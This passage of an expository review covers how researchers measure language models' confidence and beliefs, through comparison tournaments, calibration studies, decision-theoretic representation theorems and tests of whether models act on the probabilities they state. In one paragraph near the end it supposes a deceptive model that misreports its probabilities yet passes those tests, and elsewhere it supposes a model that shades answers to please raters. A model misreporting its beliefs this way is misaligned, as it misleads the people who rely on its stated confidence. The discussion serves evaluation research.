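Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, tried a similar tournament and found that it worked less well than asking for numbers directly. Each item was a pair of sentences, and the task was to judge how probable the second sentence was given the first. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models compared these items in both orders, and a comparison counted as a draw if the model's answer changed with the order. For one model, the rank correlation with people's probability judgments was 0.64 with comparisons and 0.69 with direct numbers. For the other, it was 0.70 and 0.74.

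Wang and colleagues blame the noise in comparing unrelated passages. To decide whether it is more likely that a man with a guitar is a professional or that a woman with an umbrella is late for work, a model has to estimate both probabilities anyway. The comparison saves no reasoning and adds another chance for error.

That can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because Shrivastava and colleagues also paired questions at random, though always from the same dataset. The tasks differed too. Wang and colleagues asked models about the world and scored them against human opinion, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues asked models about their own answers and scored them against an answer key. A model could be good at spotting its weaker answers but poor at comparing the chances of unrelated events.

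Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used both methods on the same question sets. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence in each answer as a number, and in a separate task asked which of two questions it was more likely to get right. The table gives the AUROC for the stated numbers. For comparisons, it gives the equivalent measure, which is how often the model chose the question it got right, counting only pairs where it got one right and one wrong.

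| Questions | Stated numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Comparisons did better on four sets and worse on two, and they were no better than chance on common misconceptions. The model compared the questions before it answered them, so it had less information to use than the models in Shrivastava and colleagues' tournament.

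Steyvers and colleagues then trained the model on one task, either stating numbers or making comparisons, and tested it on the other. Neither kind of training improved performance on the other task, and Llama 3.1 70B showed the same lack of transfer. If both tasks relied on the same confidence signal, training on one should help with the other. The researchers conclude that the models learned two separate routines. But a shared signal may still exist, and each kind of training may have only taught the model how to express it in one format.

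### Stated numbers in newer models

All five models in Shrivastava and colleagues' study are now obsolete, and comparisons may improve less on the stated numbers of newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores for the numbers that more recent models stated. A Brier score is an average squared error, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and scored 0.103. A model with the same accuracy that always said 76% would score 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. Always saying 76% would already be calibrated, so Claude can only have beaten that score by giving higher numbers to answers that were more likely to be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, also better than the 0.143 it would have got by always stating its own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.247 it would have got the same way.

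*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found less encouraging results when it asked five models about the contents of tables. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.81. Its confidence averaged 89%, while the other models averaged 95% to 99%. A tournament seems most likely to help when the numbers are bunched this close to 100%, because they leave little room to rank the answers.

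More capable models don't always rank their answers better, at least according to *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026). GPT-5 had the highest AUROC, at 0.92, but GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.87, ahead of the more accurate GPT-4.1-mini at 0.79. These figures are uncertain because the models were tested on few cases. GPT-4.1-mini got 96.3% of 108 cases right, so its AUROC depends heavily on its confidence in just four wrong answers.

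### What a good order is useful for

A good ranking of answers by confidence is enough to decide which ones to withhold or send to a person. If a doctor has time to review three of Model 1's ten answers, reviewing the three with the lowest confidence will cover all three mistakes. The model's overconfidence does no harm here because, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves selective accuracy the same. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that with a rank-calibrated score, raising the confidence threshold for answering can't increase the expected error among the remaining answers.

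The order doesn't show how many answers are wrong. Model 1's ten answers could be in the same order whether nine were right or only two, so the doctor wouldn't know if reviewing three was enough.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) shows how easy this is to overlook. The study used tournaments to rank six models' confidence on programming questions in 37 languages. It measured overconfidence by rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting the model's accuracy. By this measure, weaker models tended to be overconfident and the strongest were sometimes underconfident.

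But the rescaling gives the lowest-ranked question a 0 and the highest-ranked a 1, no matter how many questions the model gets right. If the scores are spread evenly, they average about 0.5 for every model. A model with 90% accuracy would then look underconfident and one with 20% accuracy overconfident, even if both ranked their answers perfectly. The study also found overconfidence in the models' stated numbers, which don't have this problem.

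Labelled data can supply the missing error rate. A hospital could check 200 of a model's past diagnoses and sort them by confidence. If 4 of the 100 most confident diagnoses were wrong, the hospital could expect about 4% of similar diagnoses with equally high confidence to be wrong. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) extends this by combining several uncertainty scores with the model's record on similar questions.

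An error rate measured on one kind of question may not hold for another. *BAS* (2026) finds that large models have almost no calibration error on medical multiple-choice questions but can be severely overconfident on harder tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that models are most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. A hospital that switched from asking a model about common complaints to asking about rare diseases would therefore need to measure the error rate again on a new sample.

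### Whose uncertainty is it?

A model's ranking of questions by confidence is useful if it predicts which ones the model answers correctly, but the ranking may not be based on the model's own uncertainty. A teacher can often predict which exam questions a student will get wrong without knowing the student, because some questions are hard for nearly everyone. A model could likewise rank questions using signs of general difficulty, such as length or an obscure subject.

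Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested for this by comparing models with one another. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, yes or no. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

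Moran and Whiting then looked at questions that one model said it could solve and another said it could not. If each model's confidence reflected its own strengths, the one that said yes should do better. It did only slightly better, and that advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences in the models' overall accuracy. A model's confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could.

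A yes or no is a crude measure, and these models usually judged a question before trying to answer it. Shrivastava and colleagues' models could see their answers, which helped. When the researchers hid the answers and asked GPT-4o which question was harder for it, its average selective accuracy fell from 87.2% to 81.9%. That was only about two points below the 84.0% from stated numbers with the answers in view, so much of the information came from the questions alone.

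The benefit of seeing the answers doesn't show that GPT-4o was reporting its own uncertainty either, because a different model might spot the same weak answers. Researchers could check by having a second model run the same tournament on the first model's answers. If it ranked them just as well, the ranking would still help identify likely errors, but it wouldn't be evidence of anything that only the first model knew. Stated confidence may also reflect something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

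## Can beliefs be separated from preferences in a ranking of options?

A model's stated confidence may not reflect its beliefs, so a researcher might try to infer them from its choices. Economists and philosophers have done this with people for about a century. This is difficult because a choice depends on what someone wants as well as on what they believe.

### From bets to beliefs

Suppose a doctor can choose between a ticket that pays $100 if the smoker has reflux and one that pays $100 if the smoker is having a heart attack. If the doctor takes the reflux ticket, we would normally infer that the doctor thinks reflux is more likely, because the prize is the same. Savage turned this inference into a definition. A person considers event E at least as likely as event F if, whenever one prize is better than another, they like "the better prize if E, otherwise the worse one" at least as much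 as "the better prize if F, otherwise the worse one".

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already shown how to get numbers from choices as well as an order. As Elliott explains in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, this approach measures values first and probabilities second:

1. Find an event, such as a coin landing heads, where the person doesn't care whether they win a prize if it happens or if it doesn't. The person must give this event a probability of 1/2.
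2. Use the coin to measure values. If the person is indifferent between prize C for certain and a coin toss for prize A or prize B, then C's value is halfway between the other two.
3. To find the probability of event E, look for a certain prize C that is exactly as good as "A if E, otherwise B". Then

P(E) = (value of C − value of B) / (value of A − value of B)

Suppose the doctor values A at 100 and B at nothing. If the doctor values a bet that pays A if the smoker is having a heart attack, and B otherwise, the same as a certain prize worth 22, then the doctor gives a heart attack a probability of 22%.

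Savage's theorem, published in 1954, starts from preferences between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. If a person's preferences meet his conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities and one scale of value, apart from the scale's zero point and unit, for which the person always prefers the act with the higher expected value. Besides completeness, transitivity and the fine division of possibilities described earlier, Savage required that a better prize be better in every state the person considers possible, and that the size of the prize not affect which event the person would rather bet on.

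These conditions don't guarantee that a prize is worth the same amount in every state. Savage assumed that it is by using a single scale of value for all states, and the probabilities are unique only because of that assumption.

### A prize that is worth more in one state

Suppose reflux and a heart attack are the only possibilities, and a bet pays x if the smoker has reflux and y if it is a heart attack. Two agents consider the bet:

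- **Agent 1** has credences of 0.75 in reflux and 0.25 in a heart attack, and values winnings equally in both states. The bet is worth 0.75x + 0.25y.
- **Agent 2** has credences of 0.5 and 0.5, but values winnings three times as much if the smoker has reflux. The bet is worth 0.5 × 3x + 0.5 × y = 1.5x + 0.5y.

Every bet is worth twice as much to Agent 2 as to Agent 1, so both agents rank all bets in the same order. If Agent 1's preferences meet Savage's conditions, so do Agent 2's, and anyone who applied his theorem would conclude that both agents have a credence of 0.75 in reflux.

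Comparing a bet on the diagnosis with a bet on a lottery doesn't separate beliefs from preferences. To Agent 2, a prize of 100 if the smoker has reflux is worth 0.5 × 3 × 100 = 150. The same prize if any of 75 lottery tickets out of 100 wins is worth 0.75 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) × 100, which is also 150. Agent 2 would therefore seem to give reflux a probability of 75%, although its actual probability is 50%.

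The same problem arises with all four of the smoker's diagnoses, which had credences of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. An agent that gave each a credence of 0.25 would make the same bets if it valued winnings under them in the ratio 61:22:14:3. We can make any other set of non-zero probabilities fit in the same way, so we can't tell from the bets alone which diagnosis the agent considers most likely.

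A language model could resemble Agent 2 even with no money involved. Suppose it assigns equal probability to reflux and a heart attack but has a preference against saying that someone is having a heart attack, perhaps because raters gave alarming replies low scores during training. If correctly saying "heart attack" has a third of the utility of correctly saying "reflux", the model will choose between replies as if reflux were three times as likely as a heart attack.

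The dislike could also be a fixed penalty, which is easier to detect. Suppose the model gives a heart attack a probability of 0.6 and reflux 0.4, and saying "heart attack" subtracts 0.5 units of value whether or not it is right. If a correct answer is worth 1 unit, saying "reflux" is worth 0.4 and saying "heart attack" is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the model says "reflux". If a correct answer is worth 10 units, "reflux" is worth 4 and "heart attack" is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so the model switches to "heart attack". This violates Savage's condition that the size of the prize shouldn't matter. A researcher could therefore detect the dislike by changing the stakes, unless it grew in proportion to them.

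### Values without prizes

Richard Jeffrey's theory doesn't need prizes. It attaches value to propositions, such as "the smoker has reflux", according to how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. The value of a proposition X is the average value of the outcomes it allows, weighted by their probabilities:

V(X) = [sum of P(s) × V(s) over all outcomes s in X] / P(X)

This may suit an agent that cares about the patient instead of a payment. However, preferences between propositions can again leave the probabilities open. Consider two doctors who want the smoker to be well:

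| | Reflux | Muscle strain | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1's credence | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Doctor 1's value | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Doctor 2's credence | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Doctor 2's value | 1.67 | 0 | −1.11 |

Both doctors would most like to learn that the smoker has reflux, followed by "reflux or muscle strain". They rank "muscle strain" and "reflux or heart attack" equally after that, then "muscle strain or heart attack", and "heart attack" last. A proposition with value v for Doctor 1 has value v/(1 − 0.4v) for Doctor 2. Doctor 2's value rises with v throughout the range in the table, so the doctors agree on every preference. But Doctor 1 considers reflux twice as likely as a heart attack, while Doctor 2 considers a heart attack more likely than reflux.

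The probabilities would be unique if values had neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any conversion to other probabilities would then fail for some proposition. A finite list of diagnoses always has both limits, so other probabilities will fit the same preferences unless all the diagnoses have the same value.

Konek notes that Jeffrey rejected the idea that people with the same preferences must have the same beliefs. The example of the two doctors supports Jeffrey's view, because they would give different answers if a colleague asked which diagnosis to expect.

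### Testing prize independence

A researcher can assume that a prize is worth the same to a model whichever outcome occurs, then test this assumption across tasks. The researcher could change the size or kind of prize, or, if the outcomes are diagnoses, give them neutral labels so that the model can bet on a heart attack without naming it. If the ranking changes, at least one version reflects something besides likelihood.

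Cases with known probabilities would be more informative. Suppose a researcher tells a model that half the patients with certain symptoms have reflux and half are having a heart attack. If the model accepts these figures but still bets as if reflux had a 75% chance, it must value winnings three times as much when the patient has reflux. The researcher could then estimate the model's beliefs about other patients by dividing the odds of reflux implied by its bets by three.

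The objection is that this correction replaces one assumption with another, since it works only if the model's values are the same for the other patients. Changing the prizes and labels can't reveal a preference that affects all of them equally.

### A condition for finite sets of choices

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, give a condition that a researcher can check on a finite set of choices. An agent has a budget and buys claims, each of which pays one unit if a particular outcome occurs. The researcher records the prices and the amounts bought, then repeats this with other prices and budgets. The condition is as follows:

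1. List pairs of purchased amounts, with the larger amount on the left and the smaller one on the right.
2. Choose the pairs so that each outcome appears equally often on the left and the right, and so does each shopping occasion.
3. For each pair, divide the price of the left-hand claim by the price of the right-hand one. The product of these ratios must never be greater than 1.

Echenique and Saito prove that the purchases meet this condition if and only if they fit one set of probabilities and one scale of value, on which each extra unit is worth no more than the last. An agent with such a scale is risk-averse or indifferent to risk.

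Echenique and Saito's *Supplement to "Savage in the Market"* (2015) gives an example with two purchases. In terms of the smoker, it is:

| Occasion | Price of reflux claim | Price of heart attack claim | Reflux claims bought | Heart attack claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On occasion 1, the agent buys more reflux claims than heart attack claims even though reflux claims cost 1.5 times as much, so it must consider reflux at least 1.5 times as likely as a heart attack. On occasion 2, the prices are equal and the agent buys more heart attack claims. It must then consider a heart attack at least as likely as reflux, so no single belief fits both purchases.

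To see how the condition detects this, let m(x) be the value of one more unit to an agent that already has x. An agent that spends its budget in the best way buys claims until the ratio of P(s) × m(x) between the two outcomes equals the ratio of their prices. The two occasions therefore give

[P(reflux) × m(2)] / [P(heart attack) × m(1)] = 3/2

[P(heart attack) × m(4)] / [P(reflux) × m(3)] = 1

If we multiply these equations, the probabilities cancel, which leaves

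[m(2) × m(4)] / [m(1) × m(3)] = 3/2

But m(2) can't be greater than m(1), and m(4) can't be greater than m(3), so the left side is at most 1. The pairs in the condition are 2 > 1 from occasion 1 and 4 > 3 from occasion 2, and the product of their price ratios is 3/2 × 1 = 1.5, which is too high.

The purchases do fit an agent that values the same amount differently depending on the outcome. Suppose the agent considers the two outcomes equally likely. If the smoker has reflux, one more unit is worth 3 to an agent with two units and 1 to an agent with three. If the smoker is having a heart attack, one more unit is worth 2 to an agent with one unit and 1 to an agent with four. At the amounts bought, these values are in the ratios 3 : 2 and 1 : 1, the same as the prices. The purchases meet Echenique and Saito's weaker condition for such agents, which compares only amounts bought for the same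 outcome.

The condition can therefore detect some values that depend on the outcome, but it can't detect Agent 2's. Agent 2 values winnings three times as much in one state whatever their size, so its purchases are the same as those of an agent with credences of 0.75 and 0.25. The prices also have to vary enough, because the stronger and weaker conditions always give the same result if every amount the agent buys for one outcome is larger than every amount it buys for the other.

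A failed test can also be hard to interpret. Echenique and Saito describe a risk-averse agent that considers two outcomes equally likely but doesn't maximize expected value. It buys two claims on each outcome when the prices are 1 and 2, but eight on one outcome and none on the other when the prices are equal. These purchases fail the test even though the agent has definite probabilities.

People often fail similar tests. Echenique, Imai and Saito find in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* that most people's choices fit some scale of value for bundles of claims. People also respond to price changes in the direction that Savage's theory predicts, but too weakly to fit it.

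Andrews proposes applying the condition to language models, and reported in August 2026 that nobody seemed to have done so. Andrews also proposes a score for how badly the choices fail. One amount counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a number e, and the score is the largest e, up to 1, at which the choices pass. In the example, the choices fail until e falls to 0.75, where 4 no longer counts as larger than 3, so that is the score. Even a score of 1 would not determine the model's beliefs and values, as Agent 2 shows.

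### Does a model want the prize?

Money is a reasonable prize for a person because it buys useful things whichever outcome occurs. There are exceptions, such as the smoker, who might value $1,000 more if he is having a heart attack because he will have hospital bills. But researchers can pay people and see whether they work for money or give it up for other things.

The assumption that a language model wants money is harder to justify, because the model can't collect any. If it chooses a $100 prize over a $10 one, it may only be continuing the text as a person would. Points have the same problem, since a prompt can promise a million points without giving the model anything.

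A researcher could instead use the reward from the model's training. But training with rewards changes which replies a model produces, and doesn't necessarily make the model want rewards or expect any after training. Rewards may also depend on the outcome, as in the earlier case of raters who like cautious replies.

Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each set of questions. A model that plays an investor has a clear reason to choose as if it wanted money. However, its choices might reflect what it expects an investor to do rather than what the model itself believes. For example, a model that plays a nervous investor could bet on a heart attack even if it thinks reflux is more likely.

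### Treating belief as separate evidence

Elliott uses "realists" for people who, like Jeffrey, treat confidence as separate from preference. For a realist, Savage's definition becomes a claim we can check. A researcher could ask an agent which diagnosis it considers more likely, then see whether it prefers to bet on that diagnosis. Agent 2 would fail this check, because it considers reflux and a heart attack equally likely but prefers to bet on reflux.

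A model also chooses what to say about likelihood, so its preferences can affect that answer too. A model that dislikes saying "heart attack" might say that reflux is likelier and also bet on reflux. Its answer and its bet would then agree without showing which condition it believes is likelier.

Some philosophers go further and take comparative beliefs, such as "reflux is likelier than a heart attack", as basic. They then have to explain what a numerical credence is. Konek compares three accounts, which give different results for Agent 2:

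- **Measurement:** Credences represent comparative beliefs with numbers, much as metres represent lengths. Agent 2 considers the two diagnoses equally likely, so it has a credence of 0.5 in each.
- **Decisions:** Credences represent the prices at which someone would buy or sell bets. Agent 2 would pay up to 0.75 for a ticket that pays 1 if the smoker has reflux, so its credence in reflux is 0.75.
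- **Epistemic interpretivism:** Credences are the estimates of what is true that make the best sense of someone's comparative beliefs. Konek develops this account, which gives Agent 2 a credence of 0.5 again.

The price-based account can also represent imprecise beliefs. In Konek's example, an urn contains ten balls, and between three and seven of them are black. Someone might pay no more than £3 for a ticket that pays £10 if a random ball is black, but refuse to sell it for less than £7. Their confidence that the ball is black then ranges from 30% to 70%. But this account avoids the problem of separating beliefs from preferences only by defining credence in terms of preferences. A doctor who wanted to know what Agent 2 expects would get the wrong answer from its prices.

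The philosopher Alan Hájek objects that a person can behave as if a representation were true when it isn't. His example is a representation in which someone prefers A to B because more of the voodoo spirits inside them favour A. We can represent a person this way if their preferences meet the usual conditions, but that is no reason to believe in the spirits. Konek replies that a representation theorem is only part of the argument, and that we also need an account of what makes a number someone's credence and a reason to think the theorem's numbers fit that account. Even if a language model's choices met all of Savage's conditions, we would still need both the account and the reason.

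### Getting ratios from preferences

Comparative beliefs, as explained earlier, often fit many sets of probabilities. A later version of *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives three distributions over three outcomes that rank all eight events in the same order:

| Distribution | A | B | C | Units in C worth one unit in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 4 |
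| 3 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 5 |

We could also ask for conditional comparisons, such as whether A given "A or B" is more likely than B given "B or C". These would distinguish distribution 1 from the other two, but not distribution 2 from distribution 3.

Elliott argues that preferences can provide the missing ratios. If an agent is indifferent between one unit of value if A occurs and three units if C occurs, it must consider A three times as likely as C. The last column of the table gives this exchange rate for each distribution. Elliott proves that under eight conditions, an agent's preferences fit exactly one set of probabilities, which also matches its comparative beliefs. The comparative beliefs alone may fit many sets. The conditions are stricter than rationality requires, but the argument only needs some possible agents to meet them.

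The paper compares confidence with density. We can explain what it means for one object to be twice as long as another without mentioning any other quantity, but we need mass and volume to explain ratios of density. Similarly, part of what it means to be three times as confident in A as in C may be that A counts for three times as much in decisions.

This works only if a unit of value is worth the same in every state. Suppose an agent has the credences in distribution 1, but values winnings 1.125 times as much in B as in A, and 0.75 times as much in C as in A. Multiplying the credences by these values gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, which is distribution 2. Both distributions give the same comparative beliefs, so the agent meets all of Elliott's conditions, but its exchange rates give the wrong credences.

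Comparative beliefs can reveal a distortion only if it changes the order of the events, as it does for Agent 2. A researcher who combined a model's sincere comparisons with its bets could therefore rank every event correctly and still get the probabilities wrong.

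## Do models act on the beliefs they report?

A researcher can't work out a model's beliefs from its choices alone, because the same choices can fit many combinations of beliefs and values. It is easier to start with a probability that the model states, such as a 22% chance that a smoker is having a heart attack, and check whether the model's choices fit it.

### Two tests that don't assume any values

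Yamin and colleagues developed two tests of whether models act on the beliefs they report. A researcher describes many patients to a model, asks in one conversation how likely each is to have a certain condition, and asks in another what the model would do. The researcher needs to know which patients have the condition, but not how much the model values each outcome.

The sufficiency test checks whether a model's stated probability includes all the information about the illness that the model uses in its choice. If it does, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's action shouldn't help to predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 22% chance of having a heart attack now, and treats 50 of them. If 17 of the treated patients and 5 of the others are having heart attacks, the model could distinguish these patients to some extent, using information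 that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues write that such models must "know more than they say".

A model can pass this test even if its stated probabilities are inaccurate. If 20 patients in each group were having heart attacks, the model would still pass, even though the true rate would be 40% rather than 22%. Passing the test alone means little, because a model that picked its probabilities and actions at random would also pass.

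The monotonicity test checks whether choices shift toward actions that pay off if the patient is ill as the stated probability rises. If the only options are to treat or not to treat, the share of patients treated must never fall. With three options, it is harder to say what should happen:

| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
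| 70% | 5% | 25% | 70% |

Deferring becomes more common and then less common, which is reasonable, so we can't test each action separately. Let dₐ be how much more action a is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is well, and let qₐ(p) be how often the model takes action a when it states probability p. The test requires that the average

m(p) = sum of qₐ(p) × dₐ over all actions a

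never falls as p rises. If d is 0 for ruling out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing, m rises from 0.10 to 0.35 to 0.83 in the table.

The researcher doesn't know the model's values, so a linear program finds numbers between 0 and 1 that make the smallest rise in m as large as possible. That smallest rise is the model's score. For the table, the score is 0.37, with a d of about 0.91 for deferring. A score of zero means that m can avoid falling but can't rise at every step where the choices change, and a negative score means that no set of values fits the choices.

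### What a model shows by passing

Passing both tests is equivalent to matching some near-rational agent that holds the stated probability as its belief. A near-rational agent chooses how often to take each action so as to maximize

average expected value − C(q)

where q is the list of frequencies and C is a penalty that can make the agent choose with some randomness. With one choice of C, the agent follows a softmax over expected values. With another, it balances value against departing from a default policy, like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

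Such an agent always passes the sufficiency test, because the patient's details affect its choice only through its belief. To see why it passes the monotonicity test, suppose it chooses frequencies q when its belief is p, and q′ when its belief is a higher probability p′. At p, q must be at least as good as q′, and at p′, q′ must be at least as good as q. If we add these two inequalities, the penalties cancel, which leaves

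(p′ − p) × (m(p′) − m(p)) ≥ 0

Since p′ is higher than p, m can't fall.

Conversely, if a model passes both tests, we can construct a near-rational agent that behaves like the model. We give the agent the model's stated probability for each patient and have it take each action as often as the model did at that probability. Monotonicity guarantees that these frequencies are optimal for some values and some penalty. Sufficiency guarantees that the agent treats ill patients as often as the model did, and healthy patients as often as the model did. So no further test of the same stated probabilities, actions and true conditions could distinguish the model from the agent.

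This result requires the agent's values to depend only on the action and the condition. Without that restriction, any behaviour would fit, because we could say the agent values treating whichever patients it treats. Wilder argues more generally in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that we can explain any behaviour if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent.

A deceptive model could also pass these tests. Suppose a model halves every probability before stating it, and treats patients whose real probability is above 20%. It passes the sufficiency test because patients with the same stated probability still have the same real one. It passes the monotonicity test because treatment becomes more common as the stated probability rises. It therefore looks like an honest model that treats patients whose probability is above 10%. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't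 rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent.

When the condition is either present or absent, both tests give the same result if we replace the stated probabilities with any other numbers in the same order. Passing them is therefore evidence for how a model ranks patients by risk, but not for the probabilities it states. Both tests also compare different patients on one condition, so they don't directly test how the model ranks the smoker's four diagnoses.

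### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two probability networks that an expert had built for fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. The researchers measured the size of the failures by predicting each patient's true condition from the model's stated probability, then checking how much the squared error fell when they also used the model's action.

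| Model | Average fall in error | Average monotonicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |

The fall was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. It was about 30% for Llama on diabetes, and between 10% and 22% for every model on heart disease. For DeepSeek on crying, using the action made the predictions slightly worse. The stronger models' stated probabilities therefore left out some of what affected their decisions, but usually not much.

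Recalibrating the stated probabilities against the true conditions didn't remove the failures. That makes sense, because two patients who were given the same probability still share the same one after recalibration.

Nine combinations scored clearly above zero on monotonicity. Six were consistent with choices that sometimes didn't shift but never shifted the wrong way. The only clear violation was Llama on fever, with a score of −0.011. Results were weakest on diabetes, where no model scored clearly above zero.

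Llama had the highest monotonicity score on crying, at 0.27, but also the strongest statistical evidence against sufficiency. A model's actions can follow its stated probabilities closely and still depend on information those probabilities leave out.

A model can fail the sufficiency test without hiding anything. If it rounds both 18% and 22% to 20% when it states them, but acts on the exact figures, its actions will reveal the difference. A model could also fail because it states a probability in one conversation and acts in another. It might arrive at 15% in the first and 30% in the second, and so act on a different belief from the one it stated, even if it was sincere both times.

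The wording of the request also affected some models' probabilities. When the researchers told Llama that squared error would determine the score, its probabilities typically changed by 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 points when they repeated the original question. With high reasoning, GPT-5's probabilities changed by 7 points, no more than their ordinary variation.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

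A stated probability might be only a noisy sign of what a model believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore asked nine models 16 questions about each case and looked for a single hidden number that could explain all the answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is secretly a werewolf
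- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

Three of the questions were about probability. The model gave a number, picked one of five ranges, and chose a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. One gave no rule for deciding, and the other 12 came from asking for the same decision in three ways, at four levels of risk. At one level, the three versions were:

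- **Threshold:** Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20%.
- **Cost:** Failing to screen a patient who has the disease costs four times as much as screening one who doesn't.
- **Bet:** Accepting the bet gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

An agent that assigns probability p to the disease expects to gain 4p − (1 − p) from the bet, which is positive when p is above 20%. In the cost version, the expected cost is 4p without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening is also better when p is above 20%. If we replace the 4 with r, the cutoff becomes 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give cutoffs of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

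Each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1. For each decision, the probability P of choosing to act depends on z through

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

where β is positive, so a higher z always makes action more likely. Stated probabilities vary around z itself, which puts it on a probability scale. The researchers estimated α and β from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions and predicting the probability answers.

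Each score is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Scores were between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for less capable ones. For the highly capable models, z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves didn't noticeably improve the predictions, which suggests that one number captures most of what the answers have in common.

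Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict decisions in a version or domain they had left out when fitting the formula. This still worked well for the most capable models, where z explained about 60% to 80% of the variation, but the predictions became much worse for the less capable ones.

A single stated probability was a good substitute for the hidden number. For the best models, it gave more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other answers combined. For example, if those answers scored 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability would score more than 0.86. For weak models, it was a much poorer substitute.

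Smolin and Wilder also tested sufficiency using z instead of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the remaining link between decisions and the truth was small, below 5% on their scale. However, they inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decisions, so their test was easier to pass than the one every model failed in Yamin and colleagues' study.

### The same order with different cutoffs

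The formula also gives a model's actual cutoff, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not, for each version of a decision. Smolin and Wilder compared these cutoffs with the ones in the instructions. Of the three models they show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions, and its cutoffs were nearly the same in all three versions. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their cutoffs depended on the version. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form.

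Suppose a weaker model should use a cutoff of 20% in every version, but actually uses 20% for the threshold, 15% for the cost and 35% for the bet. It would treat three patients as follows:

| Patient | Hidden number | Threshold version | Cost version | Bet version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | Screen | Screen | Accept |
| 2 | 0.28 | Screen | Screen | Decline |
| 3 | 0.17 | Don't screen | Screen | Decline |

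The answers about patient 2 seem contradictory, because the decision to screen implies a probability of at least 20% and declining the bet implies a probability of at most 20%. But in every version, the model is at least as willing to act for patient 1 as for patient 2, and for patient 2 as for patient 3. The versions differ only in the point at which the model starts to act. A researcher who looked only at patient 2 might miss this consistent order and conclude that the model has no belief about the disease.

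Smolin and Wilder conclude that even less capable models can have degrees of belief, but may not hold them directly as probabilities. People also convert a vague sense of likelihood into numbers imperfectly. Or a model may hold ordinary probabilities but avoid risk when it bets, which would raise its cutoff for accepting bets without being a mistake. In either case, a researcher who wants to know which patients a weaker model considers most at risk can compare its answers within one version. Inferring a probability from whether the model accepts a bet is less reliable.

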